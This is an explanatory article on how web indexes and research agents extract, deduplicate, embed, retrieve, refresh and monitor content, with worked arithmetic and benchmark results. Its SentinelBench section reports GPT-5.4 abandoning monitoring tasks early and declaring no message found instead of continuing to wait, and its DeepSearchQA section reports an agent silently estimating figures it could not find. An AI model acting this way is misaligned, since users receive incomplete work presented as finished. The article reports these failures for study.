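| Listing | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.550 |
| Product | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.562 |

Extracting content from articles is close to a solved problem, but extracting it from other page types isn't. On forums, many extractors treat users' comments as clutter and throw away the discussion. Product pages often keep their specifications in a block of machine-readable data, which extractors miss if they read only the visible page.

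Foley built rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these same pages. It also led on 511 pages that Foley had held back, scoring 0.903 to Trafilatura's 0.841. *AICC* (2025), by the makers of MinerU-HTML, ranks MinerU-HTML first, with 0.77 to Trafilatura's 0.55 on pages with tables. The tester's own product wins in all three tests, so the top rankings deserve little trust. The results that don't favor the tester are more convincing. In Foley's results for forums, a competitor narrowly beats rs-trafilatura, and Trafilatura scores 0.575. These figures are very close to AICC's 0.767 and 0.575.

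Computing time limits what an operator can do about this. MinerU-HTML, a small language model, took about 1.6 seconds a page on a data-center GPU, while rs-trafilatura took 44 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. A safeguard that needs less computing is to run a second extractor on a sample of each site's pages and check the sites where the two disagree.

### Removing near-duplicates

Older studies cited in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) found that about 30% of web pages are near-duplicates. Operators usually keep one copy, which saves space and stops copies of the same press release from filling the results.

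A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text and comparing the fingerprints, but one extra space changes a text's fingerprint. To find near-duplicates, the program lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each page. If A and B are the sets of runs from two pages, their Jaccard similarity is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of runs found in either page that appear in both. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, uses a similarity threshold of 0.80. This removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents, or 10.6%.

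An index of 100 billion pages has about 5 × 10^21 pairs, far too many to compare. A method called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons:

1. Apply a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, to every run of words in a page, and keep only the smallest result. The probability that two pages have the same smallest value is J.
2. Repeat this with 64 different functions, so that each page has a signature of 64 numbers.
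3. Divide the signature into 16 bands of four numbers, and compare only pages that agree on at least one whole band. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − J^4)^16, which is 99.98% for J = 0.8 and 64% for J = 0.5.
4. Compute the exact J for these candidates and apply the threshold.

The shortcut therefore misses very few pairs above the threshold. (*SomaliWeb v1* gives 98.4% for J = 0.8, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The larger problem is that pages with different content can also have a high J. Suppose the council's March and April pages share 900 runs of words from the site's template and have 40 runs each of their own. Then J = 900/980 = 0.92, and the index drops a month of permits. *SkillCenter* (2026) reports that entries generated from two unrelated research papers scored about 0.85 because they shared a template. Good extraction makes this less likely by removing the template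 first.

The opposite error also occurs when a reworded copy has a low J, so it stays in the index and looks like a separate source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and short texts inside long documents can have a low J.

Idahl and colleagues cautiously removed only identical texts. This cut 786 million web texts to 111 million, largely because the archive held 26 crawls of the same universities. They kept every address and capture time, so a user can still see where and when each text appeared. An operator who also removes near-duplicates should keep the removed text, or at least its address, and read a sample of the pairs just above the similarity threshold. Wrong removals will tend to cluster on sites whose pages contain a lot of template text.

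### Splitting and embedding

One embedding can't represent a long page in much detail, so most systems split the text into passages first. A typical passage has 512 tokens and overlaps the next by 25. A split may separate the permit table's header from the Mill Lane row, leaving a passage with a date and a number but no sign that they concern an approval. The loss shows only when somebody reads the passage on its own or when a query for "approved" fails to find it.

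Evidence on how best to split pages is mixed. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites a comparison of 36 methods in which groups of whole paragraphs scored about 0.46 on a ranking measure, while fixed windows of characters scored below 0.25. It also cites studies in which splitting at changes of topic gave inconsistent gains. In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026), Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight methods with three embedding models and found that those needing more computation rarely beat simple ones consistently. Putting the page's title in front of each passage takes almost no computation and did well in most settings, and it would at least show which council the Mill Lane row came from.

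Collection size mattered much more than the method. Using simple splitting and one of the models, Caspari and colleagues found the right document among the first 100 results for 82.7% of the labeled cases in a collection of 10,000 documents, but only 57.1% in a collection of 1 million. On a second collection, based on Wikipedia, the same growth reduced the figure only from 98.8% to 94.7%. Part of the larger drop may not reflect worse retrieval, since a bigger collection can contain good pages that the test's labels don't list. Even so, testing on a small sample of an index will make its retrieval look better than it is.

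The embedding itself loses information because it has a fixed length. Microsoft acknowledges in *Grounding at scale*, its account of Web IQ, that when the embedding model fails to preserve a distinction, later stages can compensate only partly and with extra work. Distinctions between similar names can be lost this way. For example, the embedding for a company called Harbour Houses may be very close to the one for Harbour Homes.

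Operators often compress embeddings as well. In December 2024, Exa described cutting its embeddings from 4,096 numbers to 256 and then reducing each number from 16 bits to one, which shrinks an embedding from 8,192 bytes to 32. Dropping most of the numbers does limited damage because Exa trains its model so that the first few hundred are a usable approximation of the whole embedding.

### Extracting facts and matching entities

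A language model builds a record by reading the text and filling in fields such as builder, address, number of homes and date of approval. In exa-d, these extractions are derived fields like any other. According to *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), models tend to make mistakes when a document contains several similar items, such as dates. They also miss information and put names in the wrong field.

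Small error rates add up across a record. If a model gets each of 20 fields right 97% of the time, independently, all 20 are right in only 54% of records (0.97^20). Models can fail completely on very large sets of fields. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) tested models on 35 PDF documents, and none produced valid output for a financial report with 369 fields. Newer models likely do better, and an operator can split a large set of fields into smaller ones.

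Invented values are harder to detect than missing ones because they look like any other value, while missing ones leave empty fields that are easy to count. One partial defense is to store the sentence or table row that the model took each value from, so that a program can check whether the value occurs there. This check catches invented values, but it misses real ones that were put in the wrong field, such as a date.

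The next step is entity resolution, which decides whether "Harbour Homes", "Harbour Homes Ltd" and "Harbour Homes (Northern) Ltd" are the same company. Comparing every pair of records would again take too much computation, so systems compare only records that share something, such as a postcode or part of a name. If two records for the same builder are never compared, they stay separate, and the builder appears twice in a list with its permits split between the two names.

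Wrong merges can do more damage. If record A matches B and B matches C, most systems put all three in one cluster. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes single weak links that chained hundreds of unrelated records together. Rechecking representative pairs before each merge gave the best results on four of six datasets. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested language models as matchers on 266 legal entities, giving them a new record alongside one to sixteen verified records of a company. Three models accepted matches that they rejected when they compared the new record with each existing one separately. Large clusters may therefore attract still more records. The signs of a wrong merge are unusually large clusters and records with two registration numbers or founding dates.

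### Approximate search

To answer a query, the system looks for the stored embeddings closest to the query's. An exact search would compare the query with every stored embedding, at least 100 billion comparisons for an index of Exa's size. Search engines instead use approximate nearest-neighbor search, which examines a small part of the index and will miss some of the closest embeddings. The usual measure of this loss is Recall@k, the share of the true k closest embeddings that the search returns. If it finds 9 of the true top 10, Recall@10 is 0.9.

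Web IQ uses DiskANN3, which builds a graph linking embeddings to their neighbors. The search starts at one embedding, moves to a linked one that is closer to the query, and repeats until it finds nothing closer. It can stop too early and miss closer embeddings elsewhere in the graph. Keeping a longer list of candidates makes this less likely but takes more time. Microsoft designs for about 100 milliseconds per search because an agent may search many times before it answers. It reports that 95% of requests finish within 165 milliseconds. Microsoft describes the recall as "high" but doesn't give a number.

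Exa's 2024 system divided its documents into 100,000 clusters of similar embeddings and searched only the cluster nearest the query and a few around it, which made searching roughly 1,000 times faster. To make up for the accuracy lost to compression, it fetched extra results and reranked them with the uncompressed embeddings. Exa wrote that reranking can fix this loss. But reranking can only reorder what the first search found, so if the search skipped the cluster containing the Mill Lane passage, no later stage will recover it.

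How much this matters depends on the question. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 by replacing some of the ten closest passages with the next closest. On three sets of questions with answers written by people, a language model's grades for the answers changed by less than 1%. Most of those questions needed only one or two good passages, and the near misses were often just as useful. But someone who wants every permit for more than 30 homes can't substitute one permit for another. The test collections were also small, with fewer than 80,000 passages each, and a real search error may return something much worse than the next closest passage.

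An average can also hide failures. A mean recall of 0.9 may mean that the search finds 90% of the neighbors for every query, or that it finds all of them for nine queries in ten and none for the tenth. Operators can measure recall for each query by running an exact search on a few hundred queries and comparing both sets of results.

### How the losses add up

Suppose that fetching preserves a fact 98% of the time, extraction 95%, entity resolution 97% and retrieval 96%. These are assumed rates. If the failures are independent, the share of facts that survive all four steps is

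0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.867,

or about 87%. Each step looks good on its own, yet about one fact in eight disappears. The assumed rate for extraction may also be generous. In Foley's development set, the best extractor kept 75.6% of the short phrases that a correct extraction had to contain. With that rate in place of 95%, only 69% of facts survive.

Failures at different steps are often correlated. If the same difficult pages fail at several steps, fewer facts are lost overall because the losses overlap. With the original four rates, the share of facts that survive must be between 86% and 95%. The lower limit applies if no two steps lose the same fact, and the upper limit is the rate of the weakest step. Correlation between steps therefore changes the average only modestly.

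Correlation between failures matters more. If many councils each had 100 permits and failures were independent, nearly every council would have between 80 and 94 permits in the index. If extraction instead read every table correctly on 95% of the councils' sites and misread every table on the other 5%, the national average would still be 87%. But the index would hold about 91 permits for each council in the first group and none for those in the second. An agent asked about a council in the second group might report that it had approved nothing.

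Checking a second page also helps less when both pages can fail for the same reason. If each permit appears on two pages and all failures are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 0.133^2, so about 98% of permits survive. If both pages are on the same site, an extractor that misreads the site's tables loses both copies, and survival drops to about 94%.

Such clustering is common. Li and colleagues found that on 26.7% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, at least 60% of those pages came from just one of the three extractors. An operator using either of the others would have lost most of the site's surviving pages. Operators can detect these losses by counting results for each site, but not from an overall error rate. For example, if a council's pages show tables in a browser but the index has none from that site, the extractor has probably misread them all.

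## Keeping the index current and watching for changes

A record that was right when a program built it can be wrong a week later. If the council withdraws the permit for 8 Mill Lane, the index will keep listing it until a crawler revisits the page and other programs recompute the passages, embedding and record from the new text. An operator who refreshes stored copies this way wants as many as possible to be current and can neglect a few pages. Alerting a neighbor to the withdrawal is a different task because it depends on catching one event, which may appear on one of the neglected pages.

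### How fresh a stored copy stays

Freshness is the share of stored copies that match the live page at a given moment. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), who were keeping a copy of 25 million web pages at Stanford, worked out how freshness depends on the crawler's visits.

Researchers have assumed that each page changes at random, at a constant average rate of λ times a day, and that one change doesn't make the next more or less likely. Under this model, called a Poisson process, the probability that a page is unchanged t days after a visit is e^(−λt).

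If the crawler visits f times a day at even intervals, the time since the last visit runs from 0 to 1/f and then starts again. The expected freshness F is the average of e^(−λt) over one interval:

F = f ∫₀^(1/f) e^(−λt) dt = (f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f))

Freshness depends only on the ratio of the page's change rate, λ, to the crawler's visit rate, f. A page that changes once a day and that the crawler visits once a day has a freshness of 0.63, because the crawler arrives some hours after each change. Keeping freshness at 0.8 takes slightly more than two visits per change. These figures assume evenly spaced visits. The same number of visits at random times would lower 0.63 to 0.50.

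An operator that has 100 billion documents, fetches three billion a day and treats all pages alike visits each one about every 33 days. At that rate, the formula gives a freshness of 96% for pages that change once a year, 60% for pages that change once a month and 3% for pages that change daily.

The obvious remedy is to visit pages in proportion to how often they change, but this makes the average worse. In Cho and Garcia-Molina's example, one page changes 9 times a day and another once a day. With two visits a day to share between them, the formula gives:

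| Division of the two visits | Fast page | Slow page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| In proportion to change (1.8 and 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both to the slow page | 0 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

A daily visit to the fast page keeps the index's copy fresh for only about 2.7 hours before the page changes again. A second daily visit to the slow page adds about 3.7 hours of freshness, so it is a better use of the crawler. A finer split, with 1.76 visits to the slow page and 0.24 to the fast one, raises average freshness only to 0.395. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when pages change at different rates, visiting them all equally often keeps the index fresher than visiting each in proportion to how often it changes. In another of their examples, five pages change 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a day and share five daily visits. The best schedule gives the first four pages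 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits and never visits the fifth.

Giving up on a page looks sensible only because this measure treats a copy that is a minute out of date the same as one that is a year out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina also considered age, which is how long a copy has been out of date. The schedule with the lowest average age visits each of the same five pages between 0.84 and 1.09 times, with slightly more visits to those that change faster. For a research agent, age often seems the better measure, since yesterday's version of a news page is usually still useful and last year's isn't.

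To test the model, they crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the predicted pattern. But a daily crawl can record at most one change a day, so they couldn't test the model on the very fast-changing pages that the schedule neglects.

### Important pages, bursts and change signals

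The advice to favor slow pages can reverse when some pages matter more than others. A search engine aims to answer a large share of requests with a current copy, so a popular page should count for more. Researchers added such weights in 2003, according to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020). Suppose the fast page in the table gets ten times as many requests as the slow one. Giving both visits to the slow page then serves a current copy for only 7% of requests, compared with 16% for one visit to each page and 20% for both visits to the fast page.

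The model assumes that a page changes at a constant rate, which isn't true of pages that change in bursts. If the council always publishes its permits on the first of the month, one visit on the second keeps the copy current for nearly the whole month, whereas the formula would predict 63% of it. An election results page may stay the same for a year and then change every few minutes for one night, so its yearly average rate is too high for the quiet period and too low for that night.

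The crawler also has to estimate the change rate λ from incomplete evidence. Each visit shows only whether the page differs from the stored copy, so nine changes between two visits look like one. If daily visits find a change 63% of the time, the rate under the Poisson model is −ln(1 − 0.63), or about one change a day rather than 0.63. If every visit finds a change, the crawler can't distinguish a page that changes five times a day from one that changes fifty times.

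It isn't clear what counts as a change to a page. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* that a corrected typo, a new header or a different advert may or may not count, and that search engines use private definitions. The definition affects how often a crawler visits a page. If a static page shows a new advert on every load, a careless comparison will classify it as one of the fastest-changing pages on the web, and a schedule that maximizes freshness may stop visiting it.

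Sites can save crawlers many needless visits by announcing their changes, for example with dates in a sitemap. Busa-Fekete and colleagues studied 18.5 million pages that an earlier team had crawled intensively for two weeks. Only 4% had change signals, but those pages carried 26.4% of the total importance. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the sitemaps, they found that fewer than 20% of the signals reflected a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a signal. The earlier team had assumed that the signals were perfect.

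Their method therefore treats a signal as weak evidence. Let α be the daily rate of unannounced changes and q the share of signals that are false. If n signals have arrived in the t days since the last visit, the probability that the copy is still current is e^(−αt) × q^n. For a page that changes once a day, announces half of its changes and sends signals of which 80% are false, the probability after one day and one signal is 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.49. The signal lowers the probability as much as another 11 hours without a visit would. For each signal, the crawler adds this equivalent time to the real time since its last visit, and it returns when the total reaches a threshold set for that page. The method beat the alternatives in the researchers' experiments, though these used partly simulated data.

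### Standing queries

An ordinary query searches the index once, whereas the system keeps a standing query, applies it to new material and reports any matches. Google Alerts is a familiar example of a service built on standing queries, and The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) describes Google's new information agents as the successor to Alerts.

Google announced these agents at its 2026 developer conference. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, an agent runs in the background around the clock, checking blogs, news sites, social posts and Google's real-time data on finance, shopping and sports for changes relevant to the user's question. It then sends a written summary the user can act on. For example, a user can list every requirement for an apartment and get a notification when a listing meets them, or ask to hear as soon as an athlete announces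 a new sneaker. Google had planned to start with subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans, but on 12 June it began with Ultra alone, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). Google's Robby Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Rolls Out Information Agents In AI Mode For A Fee*.

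How soon an agent can detect a change to an ordinary web page depends on how often the crawler visits it. If the visits are evenly spaced, a change takes half the interval on average to reach the index, which is 12 hours for a page visited once a day. Prices and sports scores can avoid this delay by arriving through direct data feeds, but changes to a council's permit page probably can't.

In March 2026, Exa launched scheduled monitors that could run at most once an hour. According to Exa's guide, each run filters the results by time and removes anything an earlier run returned. An hourly search adds only half an hour to the average delay, but it can't find a page that the crawler won't visit until next week.

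SentinelStep, a mechanism for Microsoft's experimental agent Magentic-UI, watches a site directly instead of searching an index. According to Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, it varies how often the agent checks and limits what the agent keeps in working memory, so that the agent can keep watching for hours or days. This avoids the crawler's delay, but the user has to know which site to watch.

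### From a changed page to an alert

After fetching a new copy of a page, the system has to decide whether the changes matter. The amount of changed text is a poor guide, because a redesign can change most of a page's code without changing any of its facts, while an important change can be as small as replacing "approved" with "withdrawn". A better method is to find the changed passages with a simple program and have a language model judge only those.

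*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that saves the text of a page, compares it with the current text once a second, and discards changes it has already checked. It passes any new change to a language model, which judges whether the user's condition now holds. The agent can check a condition such as "100 likes" from the current page alone. For "100 more likes", it also has to keep the starting number, which it can lose during a long watch.

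The system also needs to merge reports of the same event. The withdrawal of the Mill Lane permit might appear on the council's page, in a local newspaper and in a statement from Harbour Homes. Each report has its own web address, so filtering out addresses that the user has already seen won't prevent three alerts. The system needs to compare what happened, where, when and to whom. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports that some users of GDELT, an automatic database of world news events, apply a simpler rule and count all events in one place on one day as the same event. That rule merges two separate protests in Berlin on the same Saturday, and it splits a single protest if two newspapers date it differently. A system can also mistake a new event for an earlier one. If it files the withdrawal under the approval that it reported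 in March, it won't alert the neighbor.

Finally, the operator sets a threshold for how confident the system must be to send an alert. A lower threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alerts. The number of false alerts depends mostly on how rare the event is.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a system checks a million pages a day for an event that occurs on 10 of them. It detects 95% of the events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pages. Each day it sends 9.5 true alerts (10 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001). Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, even though the system classifies 99.9% of pages correctly. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours a day.

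For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one page in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 without the agent missing more real events. Raising the threshold alone is unlikely to achieve that, because it also filters out alerts about real events whose reports are short or unclear.

A second check helps more. Suppose a stronger model rereads the roughly 1,010 flagged pages and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, leaving about 9 true and 10 false alerts. At 1,000 tokens a page and $0.10 per million tokens, this costs about ten cents a day, compared with $100 for using the same model on all million pages. But the 1% may be too low, because the flagged pages are the ones that look most like a real event, such as an article on the anniversary of a protest, and the second model may misclassify them too. If it keeps 10% of the false alerts, 100 remain,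 along with about 9 true ones.

Watching fewer pages also reduces false alerts. With 1,000 well-chosen pages, the original system would send about one false alert a day, but it would miss anything that appears elsewhere. Some operators may prefer to wait until several sites report an event before sending an alert. This works better for an earthquake, which many sites will report, than for a zoning decision that only one council posts.

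Missed events are harder to count than false alerts because they leave no alert to check. *The Pulse of Mood Online* (2024) detected events from shifts in emotion on Twitter. A manual search of the news linked between 82% and 84% of the detections to real events, depending on the dataset. The study does not report recall, the share of all real events that were detected, because finding every event would have meant labeling every tweet. An operator can get a partial estimate of recall by counting how many known events from another source, such as a council's permit register, triggered an alert.

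### What researchers found in GDELT

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, shows these problems in a long-running system. It launched in 2013, and its records go back to 1979. According to the GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*, it translates news from 65 languages into English as it arrives. Its event database then reduces sentences to who did what to whom. For example, a report that US Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support for Syria's president is recorded as the US government disapproving of the Russian government. A researcher can search this database for every protest in a country.

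*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) compared GDELT's protest counts with those of other databases. Across Latin America, GDELT's counts had an average correlation of 0.222 with a hand-coded database, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. ICEWS, a rival automatic system that Lockheed Martin maintained, did about the same, at 0.229. Agreement improved when protests surged and when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day.

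They also checked the articles behind GDELT's protest records up to July 2014. Of 431,549 records, 344,481 had a working address. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 likely protests, and a trained classifier accepted only 49.5% of those. They reported that 21% of the working addresses pointed to a true protest event, but the published counts imply 16%, so the 21% presumably has a different base. Repeated reports of real protests also lower this figure, so it does not measure GDELT's precision, though it is often taken to. GDELT was never designed to remove repeats. The 49.5% comes closer to the share of distinct events that were real. ICEWS did better on this test, with about 80% of its keyword-filtered events accepted.

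Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar share by hand. They extracted 379,747 protest events that GDELT had recorded in six European countries between 2015 and 2020, and drew 1,000 at random. Four coders read the articles behind each one, using the Internet Archive where pages had vanished. They confirmed 448 events and rejected 552. Some articles didn't mention a protest. In others, GDELT had the place wrong, often assigning protests in Hong Kong to the United Kingdom. The coders also rejected events whose articles they couldn't find, but fewer than 3% of all events had no usable article.

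Classifiers that used only GDELT's own fields, such as the tone of the coverage and the number of articles, couldn't separate true events from false ones. Adding the text of the articles raised precision to 0.74 and recall to 0.83 on the test events. Hoffmann and colleagues then applied this classifier to events with at least eleven articles, reasoning that heavily reported events are more likely to be real. People confirmed 3,564 of the 6,190 events it accepted, or 58%. Heavy coverage was therefore weak protection against false events, and the classifier's precision on the test events overstated its precision on this different selection.

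Other comparisons are much more favorable to GDELT. Hoffmann and colleagues cite one in which its daily protest counts for Egypt in 2011 and 2012 correlated at 0.84 with those of ICEWS. These findings can all be true, because two series may rise and fall together even if half the entries in one of them are false. GDELT may therefore show that protests surged in Egypt without being reliable about any single protest. Long-term trends are riskier to infer from GDELT, because it has added sources over the years and more sources produce more reports. In 2020, *The Economist* ran the headline "Political protests have become more widespread and more frequent" based on a report that used GDELT. Part of such an increase could come from the growth of the database.

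Collections that aim to cover world news also differ greatly in their sources. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, compared GDELT with Common Crawl's news collection for the first half of 2023. GDELT had 96 million articles from 63,325 domains, and Common Crawl had 104 million from 27,032. Only 4,626 domains appeared in both. The true overlap may be larger, because the most frequent domains listed for Common Crawl often keep the "www." prefix and those for GDELT don't, so a literal comparison would miss matches. Even so, an agent that watched only one of these collections could easily miss a story in the other.

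The software that builds GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph, a companion database of the people, places and themes in each article, isn't public, so outsiders still can't examine how it produces its records. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, wrote a substitute from the published documentation and ran it on 193,550 English articles. Its F1 agreement with GDELT was 0.65 for people, 0.42 for organizations and 0.07 for quotations. These scores don't show which side is wrong, and some of the disagreement came from articles that had changed since GDELT read them. Klimin tried 577,221 addresses and kept usable text from a third of them. The share was 27% for articles from 2020 and 43% for those from 2025, which suggests that an index becomes harder to audit as its articles age if it doesn't store the text it read.

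The error rates from 2016 and 2022 don't directly apply to a system built today. GDELT relied on matching patterns from dictionaries, and a current language model would rarely mistake an anniversary article for a new protest. GDELT itself seems not to have improved much, since Klimin cites a 2025 assessment that put its accuracy at about 55% across key fields, with about 20% of records redundant. Using a model that reads articles more accurately also doesn't correct an uneven choice of sources.

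### Tests of monitoring agents

Few published evaluations test agents that wait and watch. The main one is SentinelBench, by Maldaner and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Florida. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading app and a job board. Events unfold over ten minutes. In one task the agent watches a stock and reports when the price reaches $500, and in another it must apply for any new job that requires a particular skill. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

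The researchers gave each model one of two tools. One simply pauses the agent for a chosen time, after which it looks at the page again. The other is the tool that compares the page every second. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested:

| | Pausing | Comparing the page |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 68% | 75% |
| Event never happens (20 tasks) | 70% | 95% |
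| Watching only (38 tasks) | 76% | 92% |
| Active searching or responding (42 tasks) | 60% | 50% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds |

When nothing happened, GPT-5.4 stopped watching too soon in 6 of 20 tasks with the pausing tool and in 1 of 20 with the page-comparison tool. It often stopped without claiming to have detected the event. In one case, it reported that it had found no chat message mentioning the user and then stopped, although its task was to keep waiting for one. The page-comparison tool did worse on active tasks, presumably because a new attachment inside an unopened conversation doesn't change the visible text.

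When the tasks were stretched to 40 minutes, success fell to 56% with pausing, at a median cost of $4.65, and to 69% with comparing, at a median cost of $0.48. Watching for weeks would make this cost gap far larger and give the agent many more chances to stop early.

A low false-alarm rate can be misleading on its own. GPT-4o with the pausing tool passed all 20 tasks in which nothing happened, but an agent that never reports anything would also pass those 20 tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in just 53% of the tasks where it only had to notice an event. Twenty tasks are also too few to measure the rates that matter for rare events. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%, while the system in the million-page example needed a rate near 0.001%.

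GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones are probably better at waiting. SentinelBench's larger limitation is that it gives the agent the right website at the start, and in 80 of the 100 tasks the event occurs within minutes. An apartment hunter's agent has to work out where a listing might appear, depends on a crawler to fetch it, and may have nothing to report for a month. Google and Exa give no detection or false-alarm rates for their services under those conditions.

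## Answering questions that need a complete list

An agent that needs one fact can stop as soon as it finds it. The name of the builder at 8 Mill Lane might appear on the council's page, in a local newspaper and on the builder's own site, and the index needs to include only one of them. Listing every builder that got permission for more than 30 homes in spring 2026 is harder. The agent needs at least one page for each permit, including permits that appear only on one council's site, and it can't tell when it has found them all.

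Small error rates add up across a list just as they do across the fields of a record. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of finding each item on a 50-item list, it has only about an 8% chance of finding them all.

Ordinary web search is designed to find the one best page, as NewsCatcher points out, and even a specialized engine returns only part of a list in one search. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) tested biomedical questions on Elicit, which sells search over scientific papers, and on four web search engines set to return only academic sources. Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the relevant papers, and the next best engine's contained 40.3%. Prasad works for Elicit, so the ranking may be biased, but Elicit had no reason to exaggerate how much its own search missed.

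### The list-building loop

The agent first splits the question into parts. For the permits, it might list the councils and search each one separately, using several wordings because one council "approves" an application and another "grants consent". *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a research system for companies, which lists everything the answer must cover before it searches. Without such a list, an agent tends to plan around the tools it has and give some parts of the question much less attention than others.

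An agent can give an incomplete list because it divided the question into searches badly, even if every search it ran succeeded. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*, a page of benchmark runs, includes a question about which universities appeared in three QS rankings for 2021: the world's top 20, the top 10 in the US, and the world's top 10 for arts and humanities. The correct answer has five universities, but the agent returned only Harvard and Yale, with a stated confidence of 55%. It never ran a separate search for the US ranking.

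The agent then searches each part. Clarke (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, treats this stage as a choice between reading further down a ranking the agent already has and writing a new query to get another. Reading further is rarely worthwhile when the agent needs a single fact, because a better query will usually put that fact near the top, but for a list the 40th result may be as valuable as the first. Clarke tested the framework on finding as many relevant documents as possible with limited reading, and found that both the retrieval method and how the agent chose between the two actions made a material difference.

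The agent should record each candidate in a table with its source page as it finds it, instead of relying on its working memory. *Don't Stop Early* lists "context explosion" among the common failures of research agents, meaning that old results pile up in the model's input until they interfere with its work. The paper's system gives each step only the results it needs. The agent can keep doubtful candidates at this stage, since a later check can remove a false one but can't recover one that the agent threw away.

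Next, the agent merges duplicates. This is entity resolution again, but with a few hundred candidates instead of billions of records, so the agent can open pages to settle difficult cases. Mistakes can still change the answer. Suppose the question is about each builder's total, and Harbour Homes got permission for 20 homes on each of two sites. If the agent lists the company under two names, neither entry passes 30, and the agent wrongly leaves it out. If the two permits instead belong to different companies and the agent merges them, it adds a builder that doesn't qualify.

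Finally, the agent checks every candidate against every condition. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 Pro correctly listed the botanists with papers in an Oxford collection but didn't remove those who had held a particular professorship, whom the question excluded. In another, Google's research agent found the right countries but couldn't find their freight tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. An agent that can't verify a condition would do better to list the candidate separately as uncertain than to silently drop it, which can lower recall, or silently keep it, which can lower precision.

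### Deciding when to stop

When an agent stops finding new permits, it may have found them all or run out of good queries. Several systems add a separate check to tell which.

The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) mainly tracks how many new documents recent searches have returned. The agent continues as long as new documents keep arriving. If searches return few or no new ones and parts of the question remain uncovered, the controller prompts the agent to try another direction. It also intervenes when the queries drift far from the original question, because an agent can keep finding new but irrelevant pages indefinitely. It stops the agent when the search looks exhausted.

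*Harness-Search* (2026) treats the agent's decision to stop as a proposal. A second model, the auditor, tries to write the answer from the evidence so far and checks whether the evidence is complete, supports the answer and fits together. If something is missing, the agent has to change direction in its next turn. In *Don't Stop Early*, the system instead sets conditions for each step beforehand. For the permit question, a condition might be that every council on the list has either a permit page or an explicit statement that it made no decisions.

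These checks work from what the agent already knows. If all its queries contain "approved", it will stop finding new pages once it has seen the councils that use that word, and it will miss the councils that write "grant consent". An auditor that reads only the collected evidence can't tell that they are missing. An outside source, such as an official register of councils or a ministry's count of new permits, helps much more. Where no such source exists, the agent can use the overlap between independent searches to estimate how many items it has missed.

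### Querying the index like a database

If the index already holds the permits as records, the agent can avoid most of this loop. It queries the database for all rows where the number of homes is above 30, the decision is "approved" and the date falls between 1 March and 31 May. The database checks every row against these conditions, so the agent doesn't have to guess when to stop. Scry offers agents this kind of access.

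The result is complete only for the rows and fields in the index. A search for permits with more than 30 homes leaves out any permit whose number of homes is blank, and it does so without an error, so the agent should also count the rows with blanks. An agent that counts rows in Scry's table of Reddit posts will count some posts twice and miss posts that were removed before Scry captured them.

A row limit can also make a partial list look complete. Scry's query programs report whether they cut off any results. In the Hacker News example, the program followed replies to replies and reported no truncations, so the agent could tell that it had reached every reply in the index.

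Conditions on meaning are harder to express. A filter for the word "approved", like a search for it, misses documents that say the same thing in other words. Embeddings can find other wordings, but they produce a ranking, and the scores don't show where the relevant results stop. In Scry's search for posts about Goodhart's law, the cosines of the first and third results differed by only 0.018. An agent still has to read down the list and choose a cutoff.

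Database queries suit questions about sources that someone has already collected almost completely. According to *Show EA programmatic internet research* (2026), Scry holds over 94% of Reddit and 59 million filings to the US financial regulator. A query is therefore a good fit for a question about filings, but not for one about council permits unless a program has already turned hundreds of council websites into records.

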